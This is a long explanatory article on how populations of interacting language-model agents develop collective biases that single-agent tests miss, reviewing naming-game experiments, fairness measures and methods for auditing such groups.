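# Auditing a bias that no single AI agent shows when tested alone

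## What does it mean for a group of agents to be biased when no member is?

A group of interacting AI agents has a collective bias when its joint outcomes show a preference that the agents' individual preferences do not account for. The agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Groups of these agents already work in finance, energy, defence and social media, but most safety tests still examine one model answering alone. An auditor who relies on these tests can pass every agent and miss the group's bias. Most experiments on collective bias date from 2025 and 2026, and most are simulations with small or artificial tasks, such as choosing between two letters.

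### Agents, populations and their biases

In this field, an agent is a language model with a role, a prompt (its written instructions), a memory, and the ability to act or send messages. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) similarly describes agents as systems that combine a language model with mechanisms for planning, memory and interaction. Two agents can run on the same model and still behave differently because they have different roles or have had different conversations.

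An agent's memory state is the record of past interactions it sees when it makes its next choice. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each choice for each memory state. The rule uses probabilities because language models usually sample their answers, which means the program draws each answer at random, with more likely answers drawn more often. The same agent in the same memory state can therefore answer differently twice.

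A population is any set of agents that interact, whether or not they share a goal or an owner. Three agents that a bank uses to assess loans form a population, and so do the agents that bargain for a thousand strangers on a marketplace. The AI company Anthropic uses a narrower term, "AI organization", for agents that collaborate toward a common goal. A run is one complete history of a population.

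Individual bias is a statistical preference that an agent shows when tested alone, normally with an empty memory. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had pairs of agents try to settle on a common name, and they measured individual bias by collecting an agent's first choice thousands of times. With two options, this is like testing whether a coin is fair. They counted an agent as biased only if an unbiased agent would produce such uneven counts less than 5% of the time. A "neutral" agent may therefore still have a preference too small for the test to detect. With the 10,000 samples they took for most models, the test would very likely have detected a preference of much more than one percentage point.

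Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, define collective bias as an additional imbalance that arises from interaction and makes some outcomes more likely than others that are equally viable. If every agent favours men 60 to 40 when alone, and the population does too, the population is biased, but this isn't collective bias because interaction has added no imbalance. Flint and colleagues found that interaction can amplify a preference the agents already have, create one among neutral agents, or reverse one. When interaction creates a preference, tests of single agents give an auditor no warning. Reversal is arguably worse, because those tests then indicate a bias in the wrong direction.

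Agreement among agents does little to show that a bias arises from the group. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a small model on a grid, where each copy repeatedly chose "yes" or "no" after seeing its four neighbours' answers. The copies largely agreed when the sampling was not too random. But in all three models tested, the copies' shared preference for one word explained this agreement far better than their neighbours' influence did. Identical individual biases can therefore look just like a bias that agents developed by influencing one another.

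### When a regularity harms someone

In an audit for discrimination, a regularity is harmful when it disadvantages people by sex, ethnicity or a similar trait. Many regularities are merely arbitrary. For example, some people greet each other with a handshake and others with a bow, and nobody is worse off either way.

The same process can lead a group to a harmless convention or a harmful bias. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), agents answered a question alone, then saw one another's answers and updated their own over several rounds. One task was to choose between two neutral symbols, such as O and I, and the other was to assign sets of duties to a female or a male name, such as Jane or John. Neither task has a correct answer. When Okawa reduced the randomness of the sampling, groups in both tasks moved to near-unanimous agreement, even from a weak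 initial lean. Agreeing on O is harmless, but agreeing that John manages and Jane supports is a stereotype that would harm women if the agents were assigning real jobs.

A socially loaded word is not enough to make an outcome harmful. Flint and colleagues used word pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "straight" and "gay", but a population that adopts "woman" as its shared word in a coordination game has not treated any woman better or worse. They say that their notion of bias is internal to the coordination task and does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the earlier experiment by Ashery and colleagues, which did not study fairness. Experiments with letters and words can establish that a mechanism exists, but showing that it harms anyone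 requires separate evidence from tasks in which the agents make decisions about people.

### Two measures of disparity

For tasks of that kind, an auditor needs a number. Two are standard, and both compare groups of people.

The demographic parity difference is the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in the other. *Reranking individuals* (2024) gives the formula, which for a lender comes to:

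P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)

If the lender approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the difference is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15.

The equal opportunity difference is the same subtraction, restricted to people who merit the favourable decision, here those who would repay:

P(approved | man who would repay) − P(approved | woman who would repay)

If 50 of those men and 50 of those women would repay, and the lender approves 45 of these men and 40 of these women, the difference in approval rates is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

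One of the two measures can be zero when the other is not. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan, and the lender approves exactly those people. The equal opportunity difference is then zero, but the demographic parity difference is 0.20. Which figure deserves attention depends on what one thinks the lender owes to each group, and arithmetic can't settle that. Demographic parity can be calculated from the decisions and group labels alone, but equal opportunity also requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender never learns about the people it turned away.

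Both *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and Madigan and colleagues report only the size of the gap, not its sign. That is fine for a single classifier, but the sign is useful for a population because two runs of the same population can favour opposite groups.

### Neutral at the start, leaning later

The claim that no single agent shows the bias can mean three things, and each requires a different audit. One meaning, familiar from naming experiments, is that an agent is neutral when its memory is empty but favors one option in situations that arise through interaction.

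An agent that assigns tasks to Jane or John might pick each name half the time when it has no history, but pick John 60% of the time after a disagreement with a colleague, whichever name it proposed before. If it is tested with an empty memory, it passes, because the test never includes a disagreement. In a population of such agents, disagreements happen constantly, at least early on, and each one makes the agents involved slightly more likely to pick John.

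Something like this happened with the letters Q and M in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. An agent running on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction and 48.7% in its second, both statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In its third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time. Only the contents of its memory had changed. Strictly speaking, then, the agent does have a lean, but in a part of its policy that the usual test does not reach, so "no single agent shows it" means only that this test does not detect it.

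The lean is a stable feature of the policy, so it tends to push every run the same way. Flint and colleagues found that the larger the population, the more reliably it settled on the same word, and that in large enough populations the outcome was effectively certain.

### Neutral throughout, tipped by chance

A population can also end up favoring one name even when every agent is neutral in every memory state, meaning that swapping the two labels in an agent's memory just swaps its probabilities of uttering them. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) explains how. An agent with no preference must still utter a name, so it picks one at random. Its partner treats that name as evidence and becomes slightly more likely to use it, which gives the next partner a little more evidence for the same name. These random early choices compound until all the agents agree.

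In the extreme case where listeners copy what they hear, a label's chance of winning equals its share at the start. With two labels and an even start, each wins half the runs. If the label were replaced by a hiring decision, the demographic parity difference would be large and positive in some runs, large and negative in others, and about zero on average.

If a population of agents rejects women in some runs and men in others, with neither outcome more likely, it is probably not biased by the definition Flint and colleagues use. But if a company starts one population and leaves it running, its applicants are subject to whichever outcome that run settled on. The women it rejects are still disadvantaged, even if another run might have rejected the men. An audit therefore has to report both how large the disparity is within a run and whether it has a consistent direction across runs.

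Outcomes decided purely by chance may be rare outside theory. In Tanaka's experiments, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o had to name an object "Dog" or "Cat". Populations of 8 settled on different names from run to run, but populations of 800 consistently settled on "Cat" because of a weak lean toward it. Agents that are effectively neutral in a small group can therefore bias a large one. In Tanaka's model, the population size at which a lean decides the outcome is inversely proportional to the lean's strength, so a lean half as strong needs twice as many agents.

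Early choices can strongly influence later ones even when agents do have preferences. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents on 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48 unfamiliar ones, based on titles and lyrics. For each model they set up eight identical "worlds" of 720 agents, in which every agent could see how many recommendations each song had so far. Recommendations diverged between worlds. In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices better than the songs' appeal to agents who saw no counts did. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, this held for all 13. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small simulated economies. Sampling noise early in a run could decide where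 a population settled, but behaviour was almost deterministic once it had.

### Equal treatment, unequal combination

In the remaining sense, each agent treats the groups equally, but the rule that combines their decisions does not preserve that equality. This bias can arise even when the agents have no memory and do not talk to each other.

Take two screeners who each pass 50% of group A and 50% of group B. An applicant needs both to say yes. The screeners always agree about members of A, and they decide independently about members of B. Out of 100 applicants from each group:

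| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both screeners pass | 50 | 25 |
| Only the first passes | 0 | 25 |
| Only the second passes | 0 | 25 |
| Neither passes | 50 | 25 |

Half of the applicants from A get through, but only a quarter of those from B do. Each screener's demographic parity difference is zero, while the pair's is 0.25. This could easily happen by accident. Perhaps applicants from A tend to hold a certificate that both screeners recognise, while the files from B contain little that either can use, so each screener is more or less guessing.

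Which group is disadvantaged depends on the rule. If one yes is enough, 50% of A and 75% of B get through, so the same two screeners now favour B by 25 percentage points.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves general results about how a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair in isolation, including when advertisers compete for the same person's attention. In one example, an applicant tries twice and needs to succeed only once. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance on each try. In group A, half have a 50% chance on each try and half are certain to succeed, so the average is also 75%. After two tries, the success rate is 93.75% for group B and 87.5% for group A.

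The arithmetic behind both cases is the same. If each applicant has the same probability p of passing either screener, and the two decisions are independent given p, then the share of a group that passes both is the average of p². That equals the square of the group's average pass rate plus the variance of p within the group. The screeners in the table fit this if every member of A is certain to pass or certain to fail, and every member of B has a 50% chance of passing. An ordinary fairness test compares the averages, but the combined result also depends on the variances. When the averages are equal, requiring two passes favors the group with the wider spread in p, and requiring only one of two favors the group with the narrower spread.

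Dwork and Ilvento are somewhat cautious about their own example, because no two people in it end up further apart than before. They describe forcing the group rates back into line as satisfying a technicality, so a gap that comes from combining components is not necessarily an injustice. They conclude more firmly that testing components alone cannot safely show whether a system is fair, since careful design can also build a fair system out of components that look unfair. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which concerns systems that look up documents before they answer, uses this result to argue for adjusting one component with the final output in mind instead of correcting every component separately.

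### What an audit has to do

An audit of a population has three tasks: to detect a bias, to attribute it to something, and to report it.

Bias is harder to detect in a group than in a single agent because the decisions within a run influence one another. A thousand decisions from one run may amount to little more than one observation, so the auditor needs many complete runs. Noise can mislead the auditor even when testing a single agent. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests single agents with sets of matched profiles that differ only in a name signalling race and gender. It proves that one natural way of allowing for noise, comparing the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, makes the spread look about 2.25 times too large when there is no disparity.

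Attribution is harder because the cause may not lie in any single agent. The agent whose random choice pushed a run toward its outcome can be as neutral as the others. In the example of the two screeners, the cause is how their decisions overlap.

Reporting a group's bias is harder because there may be no single model or owner to name, and because the finding applies to a particular population under particular rules. Flint and colleagues found that Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, and that this preference reversed only in groups of six or more. A report on that model that omitted the group's size would be wrong for some readers.

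## How can neutral agents produce a biased convention?

The best evidence that neutral agents can produce a biased convention comes from a naming experiment by Ashery and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in May 2025. Groups of identical agents had to settle on a letter. In three of the four models tested, the groups settled on the same letter in all or nearly all runs, although single agents chose it about half the time.

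### The naming game

The naming game models how a group comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical rules. Each agent keeps a list of words, which starts empty. At every step, a speaker and a listener are picked at random. The speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise the listener adds it. The whole population eventually settles on one word, and since the rules treat all words alike, each has the same chance of winning.

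Ashery and colleagues kept the random pairing but let language models make the choices. Populations normally had 24 agents. In each interaction, two agents chose a name from a fixed pool at the same time. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw a record of both players' choices and its own points from its last five interactions. Nothing rewarded agreement across the population, and the agents were not told that a population existed. The prompt described a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", so the choices of five different partners appeared to come from one erratic player.

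The names were mostly single letters. Each agent got them in a new random order every time, so a letter's place in the list could not give it an advantage. Agents also had to answer before giving a reason, so the wording of the reason could not influence the answer.

The four models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. All are now old, dating from 2023 or 2024. Each population consisted of copies of one model.

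### Even alone, lopsided together

For the central test, the pool held two letters, Q and M. After testing single agents, Ashery and colleagues ran 40 populations of each model until they agreed. Their supplement gives the counts:

| Model | Single agents choosing M | p-value | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2,435 of 5,000 (48.7%) | 0.068 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,079 of 10,000 (50.8%) | 0.116 | 40 | 0 |
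| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,016 of 10,000 (50.2%) | 0.757 | 26 | 14 |
| Llama 2 | 5,010 of 10,000 (50.1%) | 0.849 | 36 | 4 |

For all four models, an unbiased agent would produce counts at least this uneven more than 5% of the time (p > 0.05), so none of the agents had a detectable preference.

The Llama populations were plainly biased. One letter won all 40 runs, which would happen about twice in a trillion attempts if each run were a coin toss. The evidence for Claude is much weaker, with a split of 26 to 14. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so Claude's populations also pass as neutral by the 5% standard that Ashery and colleagues applied to single agents. They describe the collective bias as present in all four models, but it would take more runs to know whether Claude's populations have it.

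When Ashery and colleagues built a preference into the classical naming game, in steps of five percentage points, even a small one made the favoured name win every time. The populations of AI agents might likewise have magnified a lean too small for the test to catch, but Llama 3 is a good counterexample. If its agents had any lean at the start, it was towards Q, and M still won all 40 runs.

The effect depends on the labels. With Llama 3, X beat Y in all 40 runs and Alice beat Bob in all 40, but F beat J in only 24. A fair coin flipped 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Ashery and colleagues also tried two rewritten versions of the prompt and pairs of random six-character strings, selected because a single agent chose between them almost evenly. Populations of Llama 3 still favoured one string over the other.

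### Where the lean comes from

To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues looked at how a Llama 3.1 agent responds to each memory it might have early in a game. Its choices are close to even in the first two interactions, but in the third it chooses M 56.3% of the time.

By its second interaction, the agent remembered one exchange. It repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible memories, it chose M slightly less than half the time, so a prediction based on this average would have wrongly favored Q as the eventual convention.

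By the third interaction, there are eight likely memories. Comparing each memory with its mirror image, the same history with the two letters swapped, reveals the cause of the bias. If the agent were neutral in every memory state, the two columns below would be equal.

| The agent's two past interactions | Probability of choosing M | Probability of choosing Q after the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
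| Played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and saw M | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Played Q and saw M, then matched on M | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Matched on M twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |

In the top row, the agent plays M, sees Q, switches to Q, and then sees M. After these two failures, it goes back to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it plays Q, sees M, switches to M, and then sees Q. If it treated the letters alike, it would go back to Q 84.8% of the time, but it does so only 45.1% of the time and more often stays with M.

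That pair of histories accounts for nearly four-fifths of the lean at the third interaction, and the second row for almost all the rest. After a match, the agent treats the letters nearly alike, so the bias arises from recent disagreements.

The reason Llama 3.1 responds this way is unknown. One possible cause was instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, so Ashery and colleagues tested the version of Llama 3.1 without it, using two random strings. This version chose one string 50.6% of the time with no memory, 63.0% at the second interaction and 59.2% at the third. Instruction tuning is evidently not necessary for the effect. The sizes of the effect in the two versions can't be compared, because the main test used letters instead of these strings.

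### From a lean to a convention

Matching magnifies a lean of six percentage points, which helps explain how such a small lean could decide 40 runs out of 40. Suppose two agents each independently choose M with probability 0.563. They match on M with probability 0.563² = 0.317, and on Q with probability 0.437² = 0.191. Matches on M therefore outnumber matches on Q by about five to three.

An agent almost always repeats a letter that has just worked, so more agents play M in their next interaction. Agents that still play Q then meet M more often, fail to match, and usually switch. This makes M more common again, and the cycle repeats until nobody plays Q. Ashery and colleagues regard 56.3% as conservative, because in a real run some partners have already played more games and are more likely to choose M.

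A shared convention forms quickly in the runs with ten letters. For every model except Llama 2, the agents settled on the same letter within 15 rounds of 24 interactions, or about 30 plays per agent on average.

Agreement doesn't require this asymmetry, since it can also come about by luck, as Tanaka showed. The asymmetry explains why the agents so often agree on M.

### Ten letters instead of two

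With ten letters to choose from, Llama 2 and Claude agents tested alone showed no significant preference (p = 0.100 and 0.410), but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents did (p < 0.001 and p = 0.001). Populations of all four models settled on some letters much more often than others, and the letters they favored included some that single agents had been less likely to choose at the start.

For Llama 2 and Claude, this looks like a repeat of the two-letter result, but it rests on 20 and 27 runs, so each letter would be expected to win only two or three times if all ten were equally likely. For the other two models, at least part of the collective preference may be an amplified individual preference. Ashery and colleagues had good reason to leave the letter A out of the pool. When they offered Llama 3 the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did every population.

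A later experiment shows that a shared preference can easily pass for a group effect. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve small open models. Ten of the models formed conventions, six of them as early as his criterion could detect one. In the five of those six with full records, the agents matched in every one of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list, so they had nothing to negotiate. When he gave each agent its own ordering of the list, these populations still agreed on a common name but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, so the agents also shared a preference for the name itself.

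Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, so list position cannot explain their results. But the comparison is a reason to give more weight to their two-letter test, where they checked for individual preferences and found none, than to their ten-letter test.

### A favoured convention is hard to undo

The lean also affects what happens after a population has agreed. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter, with every agent's memory filled with that letter, and then had some agents play the other letter every time. They looked for the smallest number of these committed agents needed to make everyone else switch.

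| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In the Llama models, M was harder to dislodge than Q. Llama 3.1 populations even abandoned Q without any committed agents. Claude, whose collective bias was already doubtful, showed no difference between the two. Across models, the share of the population that had to be committed agents to displace a convention ranged from 2% to 67%. These figures are rough because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also remembered only three interactions.

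Larger simulations support the pattern. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 10,000 agents that chose between two words, such as "she" and "he", using response probabilities taken from four models. They tested eleven word pairs. When any agent could meet any other, it took a larger committed minority to overturn the word that populations preferred than to overturn its rival in 34 of 44 combinations of model and word pair. For Llama 3.1, the median minority needed was 23.7% of the population for the preferred word and 0.2% for its rival.

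A harmful convention can be hard to repair if the model leans towards it. Adding a few corrective agents may do nothing, and even if the convention is replaced, a few hostile agents may be enough to bring it back.

### Is it just the training data?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may include accounts of such experiments. They gave the game's rules to 14 models and asked whether the setup was familiar. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to choose the same name again. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would converge. On this view, the agents agree because they were trained on descriptions of people agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg also argue that the program's rule for what agents retain after a match makes them trivially likely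 to match on that name again.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models do not recognise the relevant game. They asked several models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. Advice for two players, such as keeping the first name they match on, would also prevent a population from agreeing, because different pairs would keep different names.

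The objection somewhat weakens the claim that conventions arise spontaneously, but it weakens the claim about bias much less, and Barrie and Törnberg barely discuss that claim. Knowing that players of a coordination game end up agreeing gives an agent no reason to choose M over Q, and a retention rule that treats both letters alike can't favour either. Training data may well explain why Llama 3.1 handles the two letters differently after a disagreement, but the bias would still exist.

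### Copies, random partners and harmless letters

All the agents in a population ran on the same model, so they all leaned the same way and the effect accumulated. Real systems often mix models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. They tested seven families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5. Each population had eight agents per model, and each model's agents started with memories full of that model's own meaningless five-letter label. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often. In populations split evenly between two models, the larger model's label won 81% of runs for Claude 5 and 67% for GPT-5.

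Minegishi and colleagues trace this to how strongly a model favours whatever is most common in its own memory. Larger models do this more, and other agents' labels sway them less as a result. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, no label clearly dominated. None of these agents started out neutral, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mixed population of neutral agents develops a bias. It does suggest that a bias in the strongest model could spread to the others.

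Random pairing is the other simplification, and the result mostly holds without it. Passaro and colleagues also placed their simulated agents on networks, where each could meet only its neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions both involve GPT-4o. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run when anyone could meet anyone, and "he" won every run when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The individual agents were the same in both cases. An auditor who tested the four-neighbour population with random pairing would report a bias in the wrong direction.

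The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also depends on their positions in the network. On the most uneven network, the median share needed was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

De Nobili and colleagues also point out that earlier naming games with language models each used only one setting for sampling randomness. In their own game, more randomness slowed agreement with a small Llama model but sped it up with Microsoft's Phi-3. They measured how fast populations agreed, but not which word they agreed on.

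The letters are also harmless, and even the socially loaded words that Flint and colleagues used later were only labels in a coordination game.

In a university press release by Quadir, Baronchelli said that bias "can emerge between agents—just from their interactions". This is true of the outcome, but interaction did not change how any agent responds, because the probability that an agent chooses M in a given memory state stayed fixed throughout these experiments. Agents that are neutral on the first move treat the letters differently after some histories. Interaction produced those histories and turned a modest lean into unanimity.

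## Could a fuller test of one agent have predicted the bias?

A fuller test of one agent could have predicted the bias in a game as small as the naming game. Flint and colleagues, whose study appeared in *PNAS* in August 2026, measured how one agent chooses after every history it could remember, then used those measurements to simulate whole populations. In the cases they checked, the simulated populations developed the same biases as live ones. Researchers still disagree about whether this means the bias was in the single agent all along, and nobody can run such a complete test on agents that write free text or use tools.

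### A table of every choice

The rules are nearly those of the experiment with Q and M, including the memory of five interactions. The pool always holds two words.

One remembered interaction can take four forms, because the agent and its partner each played one of two words. Two interactions allow 16 histories, three allow 64, and so on. Counting the empty memory, an agent that remembers at most H interactions has this many possible memory states:

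1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^H = (4^(H+1) − 1) / 3

With H = 5, that comes to 1,365.

For each state, Flint and colleagues wrote out the prompt the agent would see and read the model's probabilities for the next word. A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before the program draws one. They kept only the scores w of the two permitted words and converted them into probabilities:

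P(i) = e^(w_i/T) / Σ_j e^(w_j/T)

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. They fixed it at 0.5. Reading probabilities avoids the sampling error of counting answers, so they could be strict and count an agent as neutral only if the probabilities for its first choice were within about 0.7 percentage points of an even split.

The finished table is the agent's policy. A simulated agent looks up its memory state in the table, draws a word with the listed probability and updates its memory. No language model runs during the simulation, which made it possible to study populations of up to a million agents.

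To check the table, Flint and colleagues had Phi-4, a Microsoft model, choose between "his" and "her" and collected 1,000 live answers in each of 64 memory states. The answers differed from the table at the 5% level in four states, and chance alone would produce about three. They also ran live populations for three combinations of model and word pair, with 20 or 50 runs at each population size, and the results closely matched the simulations.

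### Amplified, created or reversed

The main comparison covers eleven word pairs and four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B). For each of the 44 combinations, Flint and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs with 24 agents.

Populations of Llama and GPT-4o agents illustrate the three possible effects of interaction. Agents that already preferred "Mexican" to "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than their individual preference would suggest. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" collectively favoured "African". Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone more often settled on "gay" as a group.

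Llama populations settled on one word of each pair almost every time, while GPT-4o populations of this size showed only mild collective biases. Single Qwen agents were close to neutral, but Qwen populations ranged from nearly balanced to strongly biased. For the pair {her, his}, single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendency, yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". An auditor comparing the models' first choices would have had no reason to expect opposite outcomes.

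Flint and colleagues also simulated the classical naming game with a fixed preference built into every agent. Interaction could amplify that preference but never reversed it, and it never created a preference among neutral agents. So predicting the bias required knowing how an agent's choices change with its memory, and measuring its first choice more precisely would not have helped.

### What changes as the group grows

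Larger groups are more predictable. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" show this most clearly:

| Agents | Share of runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Each row summarises 100,000 runs that reached agreement. The other models and word pairs follow the same pattern, but the outcome becomes certain at very different group sizes, such as two agents for Llama with {short, tall} and about 10,000 for Qwen with {Black, White}.

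Group size can also change the direction of the bias. Llama's bias reverses from "straight" to "gay" in groups of six or more, so removing one agent from a group of six to see what it contributed would also move the group below that threshold.

Flint and colleagues' account of small groups suggests why. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck quickly fills most agents' memories. That word is more likely to be the one agents prefer on their first move, so small groups tend to follow the preference that an ordinary test measures. In a larger group, disagreement lasts longer and agents pass through many more memory states, so their responses in those states matter more than their first choice.

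The switch from luck to bias also depends on how much agents tell each other. In Tanaka's model, it depends on the number of agents multiplied by the number of labels in each message. A hundred agents that send ten labels at a time should therefore switch at the same point as a thousand agents that send one label at a time.

Larger populations don't always agree on a word. Large Llama populations often failed to settle on either word in the pairs {old, young} and {less, more}. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports a similar result in a different setting, where agents see what the whole group has chosen. Those groups stop coordinating above a critical size, which depends on the model.

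### Why large populations become predictable

Flint and colleagues explain the pattern with a mean-field equation, which describes an infinitely large population by the share of agents in each memory state. If x_k is the share in state k, then:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. It comes directly from the policy table. Suppose 30% of agents are in state i and say "African" with probability 0.8, and 20% are in state j and say it with probability 0.5. An agent in i meets one in j in 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of encounters. Both say "African" in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of those, which puts the first agent in a particular new state. These encounters add 0.06 × 0.40 = 0.024 to the flow into that state, and the double sum adds all such contributions.

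The term −x_k is the flow out. Every interaction rewrites an agent's memory, so an agent leaves its state whenever it plays. If it returns to the same state, the sum includes that return as an arrival.

At a fixed point, arrivals and departures balance in every state:

x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Full agreement is a fixed point if agents whose memories hold only one word always repeat it. That usually gives two fixed points, one for each word. A fixed point is stable if a few dissenting agents would return to the majority's word, and unstable if their number would grow.

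When only one word's fixed point is stable, that word wins. But in the table of stability results in the preprint by Flint and colleagues, both are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. Every agent starts with an empty memory, which fixes the starting point, and the equation contains no randomness, so the population always settles on the same word for a given combination. For {her, his}, both fixed points are stable in all four models, but the starting point leads to "her" for Qwen and Phi and to "his" for GPT-4o and Llama.

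Real populations are finite, so chance can push them across the ridge. If each agent picks one of two words with even odds, the share picking a given word typically strays from half by about ten percentage points among 24 agents and about half a point among 10,000. A population that starts near the ridge may therefore need thousands of agents before its outcome is certain.

### Was the bias in the agent all along?

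In their 2025 reply to critics, Flint Ashery and colleagues called collective bias "a population-level effect", driven by interaction and accumulated memory. Quadir's university press release on the *PNAS* study goes further, warning that a model can pass when tested alone and still produce outcomes nobody chose, and that "no amount of single-agent evaluation will reveal it".

Taken literally, this claim is wrong for the experiment it describes. Flint and colleagues questioned the model about one agent at a time, then simulated the rest. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, cite the study as one of several that successfully predicted a population's behavior from its individual agents. On their side of the dispute, the usual test failed because it covered only one of 1,365 memory states.

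A symmetry argument supports them. Write q(M) for the probability that an agent with memory M says the first word, and M′ for the same memory with the two words swapped. A policy that treats the words alike satisfies, for every M:

q(M) = 1 − q(M′)

If all agents start with empty memories and follow a policy that treats the two words the same in every memory state, every possible run has an equally likely mirror image in which the other word wins. Each word therefore wins equally often, so interaction alone can't make one word win more often in this game. If one word reliably does, the policy must treat the words differently in at least one memory state.

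The policy alone still does not determine the direction of the bias. Passaro and colleagues used the same GPT-4o table for {tall, short} on different networks. When any agent could meet any other, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "short" won at least 94.5%. It would therefore be odd to say that the agent was already biased towards either word.

The starting point can matter just as much. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents everyone else's current opinion and asked them to choose between two positions. The agents had no memory. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one curve described nearly all the responses:

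P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and h measures the agent's own bias. Groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every run ended with that opinion.

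De Marzo and colleagues used β and h to calculate when a majority that opposes the agents' own bias can persist. They then tested 20 opinion pairs per model, starting 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured. The calculation correctly predicted which majorities would last. The outcome depended on the group's history, but the researchers could work out which histories mattered by measuring individual responses.

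Much of the dispute is therefore about words. The lean is in the agent's policy, but the bias an auditor would report also depends on the group's size, network and starting point. The useful disagreement is over whether an auditor can calculate that bias from single-agent tests or has to run the population.

### Where calculation stops working

Baumann and Starnini offer the best evidence that a group's behavior can be calculated from tests of one agent, but they also show that the calculation can easily fail. Their agents, running on the small model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts (the accounts they followed) had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 1%. When it saw 20 of 100, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions based only on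 the fraction of contacts who had shared a post were therefore badly wrong about how far it would spread. Once Baumann and Starnini measured the response for each number of contacts, they could closely predict the behavior of populations of 1,000 agents, but this took about two million queries per post.

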